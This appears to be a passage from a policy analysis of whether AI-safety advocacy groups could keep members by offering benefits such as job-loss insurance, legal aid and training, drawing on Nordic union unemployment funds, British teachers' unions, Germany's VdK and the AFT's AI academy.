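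Gage credits the two populist committees with defeating all 11 candidates they opposed, but the correct number is ten because both targeted Senator Jon Husted. Leading the Future, the industry's main network, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. But nearly all the populist committees' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Public First's record provides a rough check because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if the wave mattered more than the money.

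A senator might fear an advertising campaign against her even without proof that one has unseated a colleague. For a single election, such spending may be the quickest way to make AI policy matter to her, and it requires no renewal notices or local chapters.

It may not last, however. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how quickly the industry's own network lost support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation after a staff backlash, another major donor reportedly regretted giving, and the network reported no new donations in the third quarter. It still had more than $20 million and promised to return in 2028. Public First would be vulnerable to a similar loss if Anthropic changed its mind. An organization with 100,000 members paying $50 each would raise far less, but each resignation would cost it only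 $50.

### What happened to earlier campaigns

Campaigns against nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for PauseAI, because they too asked the public to act against a danger that most people had never experienced. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, organized large marches in its first years but faded after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. By the late 1970s it had only a few thousand members. After NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Britain, membership rose to roughly 100,000 by the mid-1980s. It fell again after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap those missiles.

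This was a failure to keep members, but the small organization that survived the 1970s had a name, some experience and a list of supporters, so it could take in new recruits when the missiles made people afraid again. This is the strongest historical support for da Rui and Fournes's view that a movement should exist before its moment comes. It also fits Hansen's finding that threats attract members, since missiles near one's own town were a much more definite threat than the arms race in general.

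The American nuclear freeze campaign rose and fell faster. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand similar in its simplicity to a pause on AI. The campaign was largely a coalition of local groups rather than a body with individual dues, so crowds and resolutions are a better measure of its rise than membership figures. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. By those measures, its surge was one of the largest in American history. But the freeze never became government policy, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

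Common Cause is harder for by-product theory to explain. John Gardner, a former cabinet secretary, founded it in 1970 to campaign for cleaner government, and it offered members little apart from information and the cause. It recruited more than 100,000 people within about a year and had over 300,000 members around the time of the Watergate scandal. Many left after Watergate, but enough stayed for Common Cause to still be operating half a century later. A cause-driven campaign can evidently last for decades on dues and donations, although with fewer members than at its peak. That might be enough for AI safety if the smaller membership could still pay for competent lobbyists.

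The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, has lasted much longer and offers its members more. It has long organized hikes and other outings, published books and a magazine, and maintained local chapters where members meet. Its membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, when James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, alarmed conservationists by promoting drilling and mining on public land. The club had already offered outings for decades, so they can't explain that surge, but they may help explain why people stayed between threats.

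Another advantage of the outings over insurance is that they tend to attract people who already sympathize with the cause. Someone who joins to walk in the mountains is likely to care whether a company mines them. Legal aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI might attract sympathetic members to some degree, but a car rental discount would not.

### Why survival is hard to attribute to benefits

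These histories can't show how much membership benefits contributed to a group's survival. The Sierra Club had a long head start, wealthy supporters and a cause that many people enjoy in person, any of which might have kept it going without the hikes. Common Cause had a famous founder and a presidential scandal, which might also have been enough. Isolating the effect of benefits would require comparing many similar groups with and without them, including groups that closed.

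Local chapters of a movement come closer to this, because they share a cause. In *Strategy Matters* (2004), the sociologists Bob Edwards and John McCarthy studied the survival of local American groups against drunk driving, and concluded that the value of a group's social connections depended on its strategy. This result is a reason for caution about any general recipe for keeping a group going. It suggests that the friendships that help a protest group survive may do less for one that spends its time helping people with paperwork.

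Even a large sample would have a selection problem, because groups choose what to offer. Suppose 80% of the groups that provide services survive for five years, compared with 60% of those that only campaign. The services might explain the difference by giving members a reason to stay. But a group needs money and competent organizers to provide legal aid, and groups with both would tend to survive anyway. If every PauseAI chapter that could afford a lawyer hired one, those chapters would probably outlast the rest even if no member used the lawyer's services.

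## Insurance: union-run unemployment funds

Governments have occasionally changed the price or terms of a membership benefit for a whole country at once. These changes avoid part of the selection problem because the organizations did not choose them. The best-documented cases involve the Ghent system, in which unions run publicly subsidized unemployment insurance funds. Denmark, Finland and Sweden still use this system, which is named after the Belgian city where it began.

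### How the system works

Earnings-related unemployment insurance in these countries is voluntary. *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* (Kjellberg 2011) reports that in 2006 a Swedish shop worker paid SEK 95 a month (about €10) to the fund run by the shop workers' union, and got 40% of that back through lower taxes. The state paid for most of the benefits. If she lost her job, she registered with the public employment service and sent a claim to the fund. Its staff checked that she had worked and paid in for long enough, then paid her part of her old wage, up to a ceiling. Workers who hadn't joined a fund could claim only a smaller basic allowance.

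She did not have to join the union to join its fund, so the insurance was not strictly a selective benefit of union membership. Clasen (2008) asks in *Voluntary unemployment insurance and trade union membership* why most people nevertheless paid for both. Kjellberg (2025) reports a Swedish survey in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* that gives a partial answer. Union members' top four reasons for joining, out of 18, were help in a dispute with the employer, access to supplementary income insurance, access to the unemployment fund, and a better chance of keeping their job if the employer cut staff.

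The third reason is a misunderstanding: many people see the union and the fund as one package, but they can join the fund without joining the union. Only the supplementary insurance, which tops up benefits for people who earn more than the ceiling, requires membership of both. The misunderstanding seems to be becoming less common. About a quarter of the members of Swedish union funds now don't belong to the union, and in the hotel and restaurant workers' fund three quarters don't.

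Colleagues also influence whether people join. In a Norwegian survey from 2019, 40% of union members said a union representative or colleague at work had recruited them, and only 25% had joined on their own initiative. In a Ghent country, the insurance brings in members, some of whom become representatives and recruit others. An AI safety organization that signed people up online would gain members through the insurance, but those members would not become representatives who recruit their colleagues.

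### Membership with and without the funds

Union density is the share of employees who belong to a union. Kjellberg (2026) gives these percentages:

| Country | Ghent system | 1993 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 85 | 81 | 71 | 69 |
| Denmark | Yes | 77 | 74 | 70 | 67 |
| Finland | Yes | 78 | 74 | 73 | 51 |
| Norway | No | 57 | 51 | 51 | 52 |

Union density is 91% in Iceland, which has no Ghent system, but employees there must pay union dues whether or not they join. Density is about 10% in the United States and 22% in Britain, so even Norway's unions are strong by comparison. Insurance can therefore explain only part of the Nordic figures.

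Norway and Sweden make the fairest comparison because they are alike in most other ways. Nearly 80% of public employees belong to a union in both countries, but in the private sector the figure is 64% in Sweden and 38% in Norway. Private employees are more likely to lose their jobs, so we would expect this pattern if the insurance explains the difference. Norway is an imperfect baseline, however, because it subsidizes membership through tax relief on union dues. One study estimated that its private-sector union density in 2012 would have been five percentage points lower if the relief had not grown.

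Finland's fall below Norway is the most surprising result in the table. A Ghent system does not guarantee high membership, and the details of the system seem to matter a great deal.

### Finland's independent fund

In 1992, employers initiated the creation of a Finnish unemployment fund with no union attached. The fund, known as YTK, accepts workers from any occupation. It closely resembles a rival that offers the same main benefit as a membership organization but does no lobbying.

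*Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, by Böckerman and Uusitalo, uses data on individual workers from the 1990s to explain why union density fell by more than ten points in under a decade during that period. It attributes about a quarter of the fall to changes in the workforce and the labor market, and concludes that YTK was the main reason for the rest. The decline came from people born after the early 1960s, which suggests that YTK mostly attracted workers who had not yet formed the habit of union membership.

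Younger workers might have lost interest in unions even without YTK, though, and the business cycle also played a part. Finnish unemployment rose from 3.1% to 16.5% between 1990 and 1993, and union density rose by seven points. Some of the new members presumably joined for protection during the slump and left when jobs returned.

YTK was also still small when much of this happened. Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund undermining unions* reports that in 2000 YTK had enrolled 8% of men and 6% of women in the labor force. These members tended to be young, to work in private services and to earn well above the average, so it is unlikely that most of them chose YTK because they could not afford a union. YTK now has about 530,000 members, or one in five employees. Since 2005 an association connected to it has copied the unions' other benefits by selling members other insurance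 and individual services.

### Sweden's fee increase

In January 2007, Sweden's new center-right government made members of unemployment funds pay far more of the cost of their insurance and abolished the tax relief on both fund fees and union dues. Some workers' net fund fee immediately rose sixfold. Unions lost 245,000 members in two years, about 8% of the total, and union density fell from 77% to 71%. Density had fallen only two points in the previous two years.

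From July 2008 the government also tied each fund's fee to unemployment among its own members, so that fees diverged. Kjellberg's 2011 study allows a comparison of monthly fees with changes in union membership:

| Union or group | Fee, Dec. 2006 | Fee, Jan. 2007 | Fee, Sept. 2008 | Members, 2007 | Members, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate unions (Saco) | SEK 90 | SEK 240 | SEK 150 | −1% | +2% |
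| Municipal workers | SEK 100 | SEK 340 | SEK 226 | −6% | −3% |
| Hotel and restaurant workers | SEK 97 | SEK 361 | SEK 397 | −19% | −15% |

Hotel workers are younger than engineers, earn less and change jobs more often, so the fee is not the only reason they left in greater numbers. The municipal workers are better evidence, because the comparison is within a single union. Its membership losses halved when its fee fell by a third. The financial crisis that autumn is a rival explanation, though, since it probably frightened some people into keeping their insurance.

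Slower trends can't explain much of the drop. Union density had been declining by less than a percentage point a year, and the share of workers on temporary contracts, who seldom join unions, was about the same in 2007 as in 2006. Low unemployment in 2007 probably made the losses worse, because people who felt safe in their jobs saw less reason to pay.

Some members left the insurance funds but stayed in their unions. In 2007, the share of union members outside the funds rose from 3.7% to 8%, or about 231,000 people. They must have valued something else about membership, which is encouraging for an organization worried about losing all its members if its main benefit becomes too expensive.

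But members who leave over price do not necessarily return when the price falls. Fees returned to roughly their old level in 2014. White-collar union density then held steady, while blue-collar density kept falling, to 58% in 2023. *Den svenska modellen 2026* (Kjellberg, 2026) reports that blue-collar density had recovered only to 59% by 2025.

The government said it wanted to make unions moderate their wage demands by charging their members more when unemployment rose. Kjellberg finds that this failed. Bandau (2017) describes the changes as a deliberate erosion of the Ghent system and gives them more weight than long-term economic changes. Whatever its motive, the government caused the unions' largest losses since a failed general strike in 1909 by altering a subsidy. An AI safety organization that relied on a subsidized benefit would give the same power to politicians it might need to oppose.

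### Denmark's cheaper unions

In 2002 another center-right government let Danish unemployment funds recruit across occupations. This helped a group of "alternative" unions, which offer an unemployment fund, other insurance and legal help in individual disputes. They can charge much less because they generally do not negotiate industry-wide agreements and have no workplace representatives. One calls itself Bedst og Billigst ("Best and Cheapest"). Another, Det Faglige Hus, grew from 17,126 members in 2012 to 50,824 in 2018, according to worker-participation.eu.

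By the end of 2023 the alternative unions had almost 387,000 members, one in five Danish union members. Overall density had fallen only from 74% to 68% since 2000, but without the alternative unions it fell from 72% to 54%. The overall figure, which FAOS (2026), a research center at the University of Copenhagen, still puts at 68% in 2025, therefore hides most of the decline in the unions that bargain. Ibsen, Høgedahl and Scheuer argue in *Free riders* that the alternative unions free-ride on institutions that the traditional unions support.

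Ilsøe, in *Dealing with Alternatively Organized Workers*, notes from earlier surveys that price and poor individual service from the old union were among the main reasons people gave for switching. But Høgedahl, in *Fagforening på markedsvilkår*, finds that workers who vote for right-of-center parties are markedly more likely to choose an alternative union, as are those with no workplace representative or collective agreement. Some switchers may have objected to the traditional unions' politics and left even if the price had been the same.

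Krifa, a large alternative union, has more than 200,000 members in Denmark but about 2,000 in Norway, where it also offers cheap legal aid but there is no Ghent system, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *"Yellow" trade union struggles to gain foothold in Norway*. Its Norwegian membership has long been near that level. Other differences between the two countries may contribute, but a gap this large suggests that cheap legal aid is much harder to sell without an unemployment fund.

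### Who buys the insurance alone

After two or three decades, YTK covers a fifth of Finnish employees, alternative unions have a fifth of Danish union members, and a quarter of the people in Swedish union funds do not belong to the union. Most members evidently did not leave as soon as they could buy the insurance separately. A benefit organization facing a similar rival might keep most of its members for many years.

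That may be too optimistic for AI safety. People who stayed in the traditional unions also got a representative at work, protection in disputes and the approval of their colleagues. People who bought only the insurance were disproportionately young, in private services or at workplaces without a union. An AI safety organization would have no presence where its members work, so nearly all of them would resemble this second group. It should probably expect to lose a larger share of them, and to lose them sooner.

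The Nordic evidence is also more about bargaining than lobbying. A Dane who switches to a cheaper union mostly stops paying for the negotiation of agreements that raise her own wages. If people will give that up to save money, they are unlikely to pay much extra for an AI inspection law whose value to them is far less certain.

### Insurance against job loss from AI

Unemployment insurance may be an obvious benefit to offer people who fear that AI will take their jobs. Mass layoffs have not yet arrived. UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) describes a project that matches unemployment claims with each occupation's exposure to AI. Up to May 2026, the project found no statewide surge in layoffs in highly exposed jobs, though there were early signs of disruption. An organization could therefore start selling cover before most of the claims arrive,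 but it would have little experience on which to base its prices.

A start-up called Singularity has already tried to sell insurance against losing a job to AI. It announced the product, SingularityShield, in London in May 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI job loss insurance unveiled by YC-backed Singularity* (2025). Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reports that the policy pays up to half of a worker's net salary for three, six or twelve months if the worker loses the job involuntarily and Singularity's own index of AI displacement is above an agreed level.

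Tying payouts to the index avoids arguments about whether AI caused a particular layoff. But a translator whose employer replaces her with AI gets nothing if the index is too low that month, and the company that calculates the index also sells the policy. At the launch, Singularity spoke of partnering with insurers in the future, so it apparently still had to find someone to bear the risk, which is the hardest part.

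*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes something closer to the Ghent system for the United States. Unions and worker centers would run funds alongside the state unemployment systems, and workers could choose between them. Employers, workers and the federal government would pay in, and the states would transfer enough money to cover benefits. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

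Only certified labor organizations could run these funds. An AI safety organization would probably not qualify, so it would have to work with a union that did. A union also has an advantage as an insurer because it can bargain to prevent some of the layoffs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that unions have already won contract protections against displacement.

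### A fund with 100,000 members

Suppose an organization insures 100,000 members without a subsidy. Each has a 3% chance of losing their job in a given year, and each claim costs $6,000. That means about 3,000 claims a year, which cost $18 million, or $180 per member before administrative costs.

If layoffs were independent of one another, the fund would be very safe. Claims would exceed 3,162 in fewer than one year in 500, and a reserve of $1 million, or $10 per member, would pay for that many. Car insurance claims are roughly independent, which is one reason car insurance suits the farm organizations that sell it.

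But if a new AI system raised everyone's risk to 12%, there would be 12,000 claims costing $72 million, and the fund would be $54 million short. This is correlated risk, meaning that the same event causes many members to claim at once. Recruiting more members would not help, because they would face the same risk. The organization could save for the bad year, but if it set aside $20 per member annually, the sum it might otherwise spend on politics, it would need 27 years to cover the shortfall.

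It could raise the price to $720 instead. Swedish unions did something similar on a smaller scale after the financial crisis. The metalworkers' fund raised its monthly fee from SEK 209 to SEK 384 in May 2009 as its members lost their jobs, and the building workers' union had to abolish its supplementary income insurance because of rising unemployment. Swedes had joined unions for protection in the slump of the early 1990s, but union density did not rise in 2009, probably because the protection became more expensive just when people needed it.

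AI could also make previously safe groups expensive to insure. The Swedish fund for university graduates has long been among the cheapest because its members seldom lose their jobs. In May 2026 it had 817,352 members, of whom 2.1% were unemployed, and it paid out SEK 257 million in benefits, according to Akademikernas a-kassa's *Statistics* (2026). If unemployment among its members quadrupled, as the risk does in the example, benefits would exceed SEK 1 billion a month.

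### When the safest members leave

The 3% average could conceal large differences in risk. Suppose 20,000 members have exposed jobs and an 11% risk, while the other 80,000 have a 1% risk. At $180, the safer members pay three times the $60 they can expect to get back. If half of them leave, the cost per remaining member rises to $260, which gives the other safer members more reason to leave, a process insurers call adverse selection. If they all leave, the cost reaches $660.

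Sweden had a mild version of this problem. Some union members left their unemployment funds in 2007 because they thought their jobs were secure, and the low-fee fund for graduates attracted members from other white-collar funds. The government had also ended a scheme that moved money from funds with low unemployment to those with high unemployment.

Charging each member according to risk would keep the safer ones, but a customer service worker may not be able to afford $660. A waiting period before new members can claim would stop people from joining the week they hear about layoffs. The fund could also sell the cover only as part of a package, which would make it less attractive to someone who wants only to bet on being laid off. Indian insurers offer job-loss cover as an add-on to other policies, according to the news outlet Patrika (2026).

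### Who pays in a bad year

A fund can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In the example, a reinsurer might agree to pay everything between $18 million and $72 million. If a 12% year comes once in ten years, this costs an average of $5.4 million a year, or $54 per member, plus the reinsurer's margin. If it comes once in three years, the cost is $180 per member plus the margin. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth, and a cautious reinsurer will charge more because of that uncertainty.

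Reinsurers offset hurricane risk by also covering earthquakes on another continent. AI risk would be harder to diversify, since the same system could displace translators in many countries within months. Reinsurers also usually renew contracts annually, so they could raise the price or withdraw after one bad year. Reinsurance could plausibly get a fund through a single shock, but not through ten years of 12% risk.

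A fund that promises a fixed benefit therefore needs a public backstop. Under Sweden's 2008 rules, funds paid the state about a third of what their members received in benefits. On those terms, our members' fee would still quadruple, from $60 in a normal year to $240 in a bad one. If the government instead paid only for claims above $18 million, the fee would stay at $180 in both years. That would be better for keeping members, and it would cost taxpayers nothing in a normal year.

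Congress may help the unemployed directly. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would allow up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%, up from the current standard maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Workers would get these benefits without joining anything, so an organization that recruits through job-loss insurance would have an awkward interest in seeing such a bill fail.

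Longer benefits would also not be enough if the jobs never came back. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the American system exists to replace income temporarily, not to manage a structural change in the economy. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for all workers, with higher contributions from companies that use AI heavily. Compulsion would prevent adverse selection, and contributions would rise with the risk, but only a government could impose either.

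An organization without government backing could still promise to divide a fixed pot of money among members who lose their jobs. If members paid $180 each and 12,000 lost their jobs, each of the 12,000 would get $1,500 instead of $6,000. The fund could not go bankrupt, but the cut would come in the year members had joined to prepare for.

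## Legal aid: protection for members in trouble

Legal aid avoids one weakness of job-loss insurance, because most legal disputes affect one member at a time. When one event harms many members, a single court case can sometimes settle the question for all of them, so the cost per member may fall.

Legal aid should also retain members better than a discount does. A member with a hotel discount can work out what it saved her last year, and she loses nothing by leaving and rejoining before her next vacation. Legal help is very valuable in the rare year she needs it, but she can't know in advance which year that will be. If the organization covers only disputes that begin while she is a member, she has to keep paying dues in the years she doesn't need help.

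British teachers' unions defend a teacher against an allegation only if she belonged to the union both when the incident allegedly happened and when the accuser came forward. A teacher who leaves the union therefore loses cover against any new allegation, even one about her time as a member.

### Allegations against teachers

Teachers in the United Kingdom can easily free-ride on their unions. A 1990 law stopped employers from insisting on union membership, and non-members get the same nationally agreed pay. Yet the share of teachers in a union rose from 76.5% in 1993 to 87% in 2005, while the share in the rest of the workforce fell by six percentage points. Murphy (2019), in *Why Unions Survive*, attributes much of the rise to fear of false allegations. When Murphy asked 176 teachers for their main reasons for joining, 85% mentioned support if a pupil made an allegation and 56% mentioned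 better pay and conditions.

The unions have no commercial rival for this service. Murphy phoned the five largest British insurers every year from 2011 to 2016, and none of them sold it. An insurer that sold only this cover would risk adverse selection, attracting mainly people who expect to need it, whereas unions also recruit people who join for other reasons. The rules for schools' internal hearings also favor unions, because a teacher may bring a union representative but not a lawyer she has hired herself. An AI safety organization could build similar expertise, but it would not have the unions' legal right to accompany members at hearings.

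To test whether fear brings in members, Murphy classified 1,709 national newspaper stories about accused teachers by how much they would worry an innocent teacher. A story about a teacher cleared in court counted as highly relevant, but one about a teacher who had admitted abuse did not. This left 439 relevant stories about accusations. Murphy matched them by region and date with survey answers from 30,392 teachers between 1993 and 2010, and checked whether membership in a region rose after a year with more stories, allowing for national trends and the teachers' characteristics.

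Murphy (2020), in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports that five additional stories in a region raised the probability of membership by 2.2 percentage points the following year. The average region had only about one story a year. Average local and national coverage raised membership by about one percentage point compared with a year without any.

The details mostly support Murphy's explanation. Stories about guilty teachers had no effect, and neither did stories that had yet to appear, so strong unions probably weren't generating the coverage. Secondary school teachers responded to accusations against other secondary school teachers but not against primary school teachers. Men responded only to stories about men, but women also responded more to stories about men than to stories about women, which doesn't fit the idea that people react most to cases like their own.

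Murphy also estimates that the news stories explain 45% of the growth in teachers' union membership between 1992 and 2010. This is less certain than the regional result, because it depends on a guess about what would have happened nationally without the stories, and anything else that rose and fell with them could distort it. On Murphy's estimate, about 81% of teachers would still have belonged to a union if the stories had never run.

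The fear had some basis. Murphy calculates from local government records that a teacher has a 0.69% chance each year of facing an allegation that the authorities do not uphold. Murphy multiplies this by 35 years to get a 24% risk over a career, though the chance of at least one such allegation is nearer 22% if each year's risk is independent. Annual dues were about £170 in 2015, so teachers paid roughly £25,000 in dues for every such allegation. That seems a reasonable price for help that might save a career, even if the union did nothing else.

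The effect of a news story on membership disappeared after about 18 months. Murphy could not follow individual teachers long enough to see whether the new recruits left, so the study is better evidence about joining than about renewal. In a smaller sample that included actual allegations as well as news stories, only the stories predicted membership. Demand for legal aid may therefore depend on publicity almost as much as support for a cause does.

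### Germany's VdK

The German association VdK provides better evidence that legal aid can keep members. It began in 1950 as an organization for disabled soldiers and war widows, and now represents its members in disputes over pensions, disability status and care benefits. Its membership fell from 1.32 million in 1960 to 923,000 in 1990 as the war generation died. By then it had begun admitting other disabled people and pensioners, and it later opened to everyone. It enrolled its two-millionth member in 2020 (VdK, *Geschäftsbericht 2018–2023*) and had more than 2.3 million by August 2026, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, 2026).

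For *Der Erfolg des Sozialverbands VdK*, Futh and Jeanrond (2013) interviewed 16 VdK officials to find out why the association had grown. One official described new members arriving with a case file under their arm. More than 60% of those who joined in Bavaria in the spring of 2012 gave legal help as a reason. But in a 2005 survey in Hesse and Thuringia, over half of the members who replied said they belonged mainly for the assurance of getting help if they ever needed it. Political representation ranked far lower.

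People who want that assurance are more useful to the organization than people who already have a case, because they pay for years without making a claim. Some members who join with a case leave once VdK has settled it, and some branches refuse to readmit them when they return with a new one. Such departures have not been a serious problem overall. The Bavarian association's exit rate was 3.15% in 2010, which implies a renewal rate of about 97%, or slightly less if the figure excludes deaths.

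Legal aid alone was probably not enough. VdK's association in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt also took members' legal cases, but it had no local branches, and it had shrunk to 1,800 members. The Bavarian association had more than 560,000 members and nearly 2,000 branches, whose volunteers visited the sick and helped people fill in forms. The comparison is imperfect because competing associations were already strong in the east. Still, an AI safety organization that offered legal aid through a website would be more like the Saxony-Anhalt association than the Bavarian one.

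Pausder (2026), in *Jahrespressekonferenz des Sozialverbands VdK Bayern*, reports that the Bavarian association gave over 1,500 consultations and filed 40 lawsuits on an average working day in 2025. It won €126.6 million in back payments that year, nearly €150 per member. Pausder, the association's managing director, credits its growth mainly to this work and says the consultations help determine its political demands.

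When Germany made new disability pensions more generous in 2014, for example, people who already received one did not benefit. VdK lobbied for them and brought test cases before the country's highest social court and its constitutional court. In 2022 parliament passed a law that raised about three million existing pensions from July 2024, by 4.5% or 7.5% depending on when they had begun. VdK had asked for twice as much, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Auszahlung der Erwerbsminderungsrenten-Bestandsverbesserung* (2024). VdK does not claim to have won the court cases, and a rival association, SoVD, also describes the law as its own long-standing demand. VdK may have contributed to the law, but it was not the only group pressing for it.

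Lobbying can also make casework easier. In July 2026 VdK registered its lobbying on a bill, *Siebtes Gesetz zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung u.a. Gesetze* (2026), that would let people object to an agency's decision by email. VdK's Bavarian lawyers file more than 140 objections a day, so even a small simplification would save them a lot of work.

### Free help for American veterans

The American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) help people claim benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The American Legion's *Legion service officers, appeals reps on torrid pace* (2026) reports that its representatives secured $14.8 billion for veterans and surviving spouses in the seven months to April 2026. The VFW reports $16.2 billion for 2025. Some of these people would presumably have received benefits without help, but these services are clearly very large.

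This help is also free to veterans who don't pay dues, so it is not really a selective benefit. Whitmore notes in *Congressional Statement of VFW National Commander Carol Whitmore* that federal law requires accredited organizations to provide it at no cost. Fox News' *Veteran groups vie to attract younger generations as memberships decline* reports that the Legion lost more than 700,000 members in a decade, and that the VFW shrank from 1.2 million in 2017 to just over 1 million in 2021. The number of living American veterans has also fallen, which the VFW considers the main cause, so these losses are weak evidence that VdK grew because it makes people join before it helps them.

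Both organizations had more political power when they had more potential members. LAist places the peak of their power at the passage of the G.I. Bill, the 1944 law that gave World War II veterans education and other benefits. The Legion had pushed for it partly to prevent a repeat of the veterans' protests of the 1930s. More recently, American Legion (2026) lists among its February results a set of government plans that officials halted within two days and rescinded the following week. The list doesn't show that the Legion's objections were decisive.

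New benefits bring in new cases. The Legion says its caseload has grown since a 2022 law extended veterans' eligibility. The cases also lead to new political demands, such as the VFW's campaign against unaccredited consultants who charge veterans for help with claims. These consultants find customers even though the VFW does the same work for free, so a trusted name and free help are evidently not enough to keep competitors out.

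### Legal help with AI in 2026

AI gives people new reasons to need a lawyer, such as when an employer uses software to dismiss them or reject their job applications. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court ruled for drivers in a case that a British drivers' union had brought against Uber, finding that human involvement in some of their dismissals was little more than symbolic. In the United States, Derek Mobley has sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other job applicants. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored her, so she would find it hard to bring such a case alone.

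Deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people, need a faster response. A 2025 American law requires websites to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. Most victims could file the request themselves, but some would pay someone else to do it that night. Performers can also lose work to a convincing copy. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has negotiated contracts that require producers to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica, and it can pursue producers who break the terms.

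Lawyers at the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, review members' publishing contracts, including clauses on AI. This is a selective benefit because only members get it. The Guild is also suing OpenAI for training its models on authors' books without permission. That suit is a public good because a victory could help writers who have never paid dues, which gives them less reason to join. In a separate case, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and an author's share of the settlement does not depend on belonging to the Guild.

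Whistleblowers at AI companies can also get help without joining anything. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, provides lawyers, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously. A California law in force since January 2026 protects the largest developers' safety staff when they report catastrophic risks. A benefit organization could add money for living expenses or a second legal opinion, but very few of its members would work at an AI company.

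Ordinary cases would be affordable. If 500 of 100,000 members needed a lawyer each year, at an average cost of $4,000, the total would be $2 million, or $20 per member. But a single copyright suit against a large AI company could cost as much as all 500 ordinary cases, so the organization would have to cap its spending on each case or find lawyers who take a share of the winnings. It would also have to comply with state rules on who may provide legal services.

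### From cases to policy

Casework produces evidence that a poll cannot. If 40 of those 500 members had lost a job or an interview to the same software, the organization could give a senator their names, with their permission, and describe what went wrong. It could also show that separate complaints had a common cause. Equity, the British performers' union, threatened something similar in 2025, saying it would coordinate mass requests by members for any personal data that technology companies and producers had used.

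The 40 cases would not show how often the software makes mistakes, because nobody would know how many applicants it had treated correctly. The organization might also have to give up its best evidence, because employers often settle on condition that the worker keeps quiet, and a lawyer has to put the client's interests before the organization's campaign. A member who needs the money should probably settle, even if her story would have persuaded a senator.

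A more serious problem for AI safety is that a legal case needs somebody who has already suffered harm. Legal aid can help a translator who has lost her job, but not the future victims of a system that escapes human control. This could bias the organization's politics toward present harms. In a 2025 survey of about 16,000 VdK members, 63% named a single pension system for everyone as an urgent issue (Bentele 2026, *Jahrespressekonferenz des Sozialverbands VdK Bayern*). Pension disputes had long made up nearly half of the cases in VdK's federal legal department. The members might have cared about pensions anyway. But an organization whose lawyers work mostly on hiring software will probably know much more about that than about loss of control, and its lobbyists will find hiring software easier to talk about.

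Whistleblowing is the main exception, because an employee can suffer retaliation now for warning about a disaster that has not happened. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. A lawyer who had read several of those agreements could have noticed the pattern earlier. A handful of whistleblower cases might do more to prevent loss of control of AI than hundreds of wrongful dismissal cases, although they would add almost no members.

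## Training: the teachers' union and the AI companies

Legal aid mostly helps members after something has gone wrong. Training can reach them earlier, and an online course costs little more to run for 10,000 people than for 1,000. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, offers its members free training in AI and also campaigns for limits on the technology. This makes it a useful test of whether a benefit organization can take up AI safety, although three AI companies pay for the training.

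### The academy

The AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025 with $23 million for its first five years. Particle.news' *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy* puts Microsoft's share at $12.5 million, OpenAI's at $10 million and Anthropic's at $500,000. A fifth of OpenAI's share is technical resources.

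The academy is based at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan and offers workshops, online courses and hands-on sessions. The UFT says that neither union endorses particular AI tools. According to Share My Lesson's *National Academy for AI Instruction*, the training is free to all AFT members, covers the risks of AI as well as practical skills, and aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. The academy would cost $57.50 per teacher if it reached that number, or $230 if only 100,000 took part.

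The AFT publicizes the academy's target of training 400,000 teachers by July 2030 but does not seem to have published a count of how many it has trained so far. Education Week (2026) dates the first training session to March 18, 2026, eight months after the launch. To reach the target, the academy would have to train about 7,700 teachers a month from that date, so most of them would have to learn online.

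No one seems to have measured whether the training affects whether people join the union, renew their membership or take political action. The AFT had a record 1,875,222 members in July 2026, but the academy probably had little to do with that. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union gained nearly 60,000 members in a year through 179 new bargaining groups. Most of those groups were in healthcare, whereas the academy started with schoolteachers.

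A lottery could measure the effect. Suppose 10,000 members apply for 5,000 places and the academy picks the winners at random. If 96% of the winners and 95% of the losers renew their membership the next year, the gap is a little over twice the standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance. The academy could also compare how many people in each group contacted a legislator. Both groups' opinions on restricting AI would be worth asking about too, since teachers who learn to save time with AI might become less willing to restrict it.

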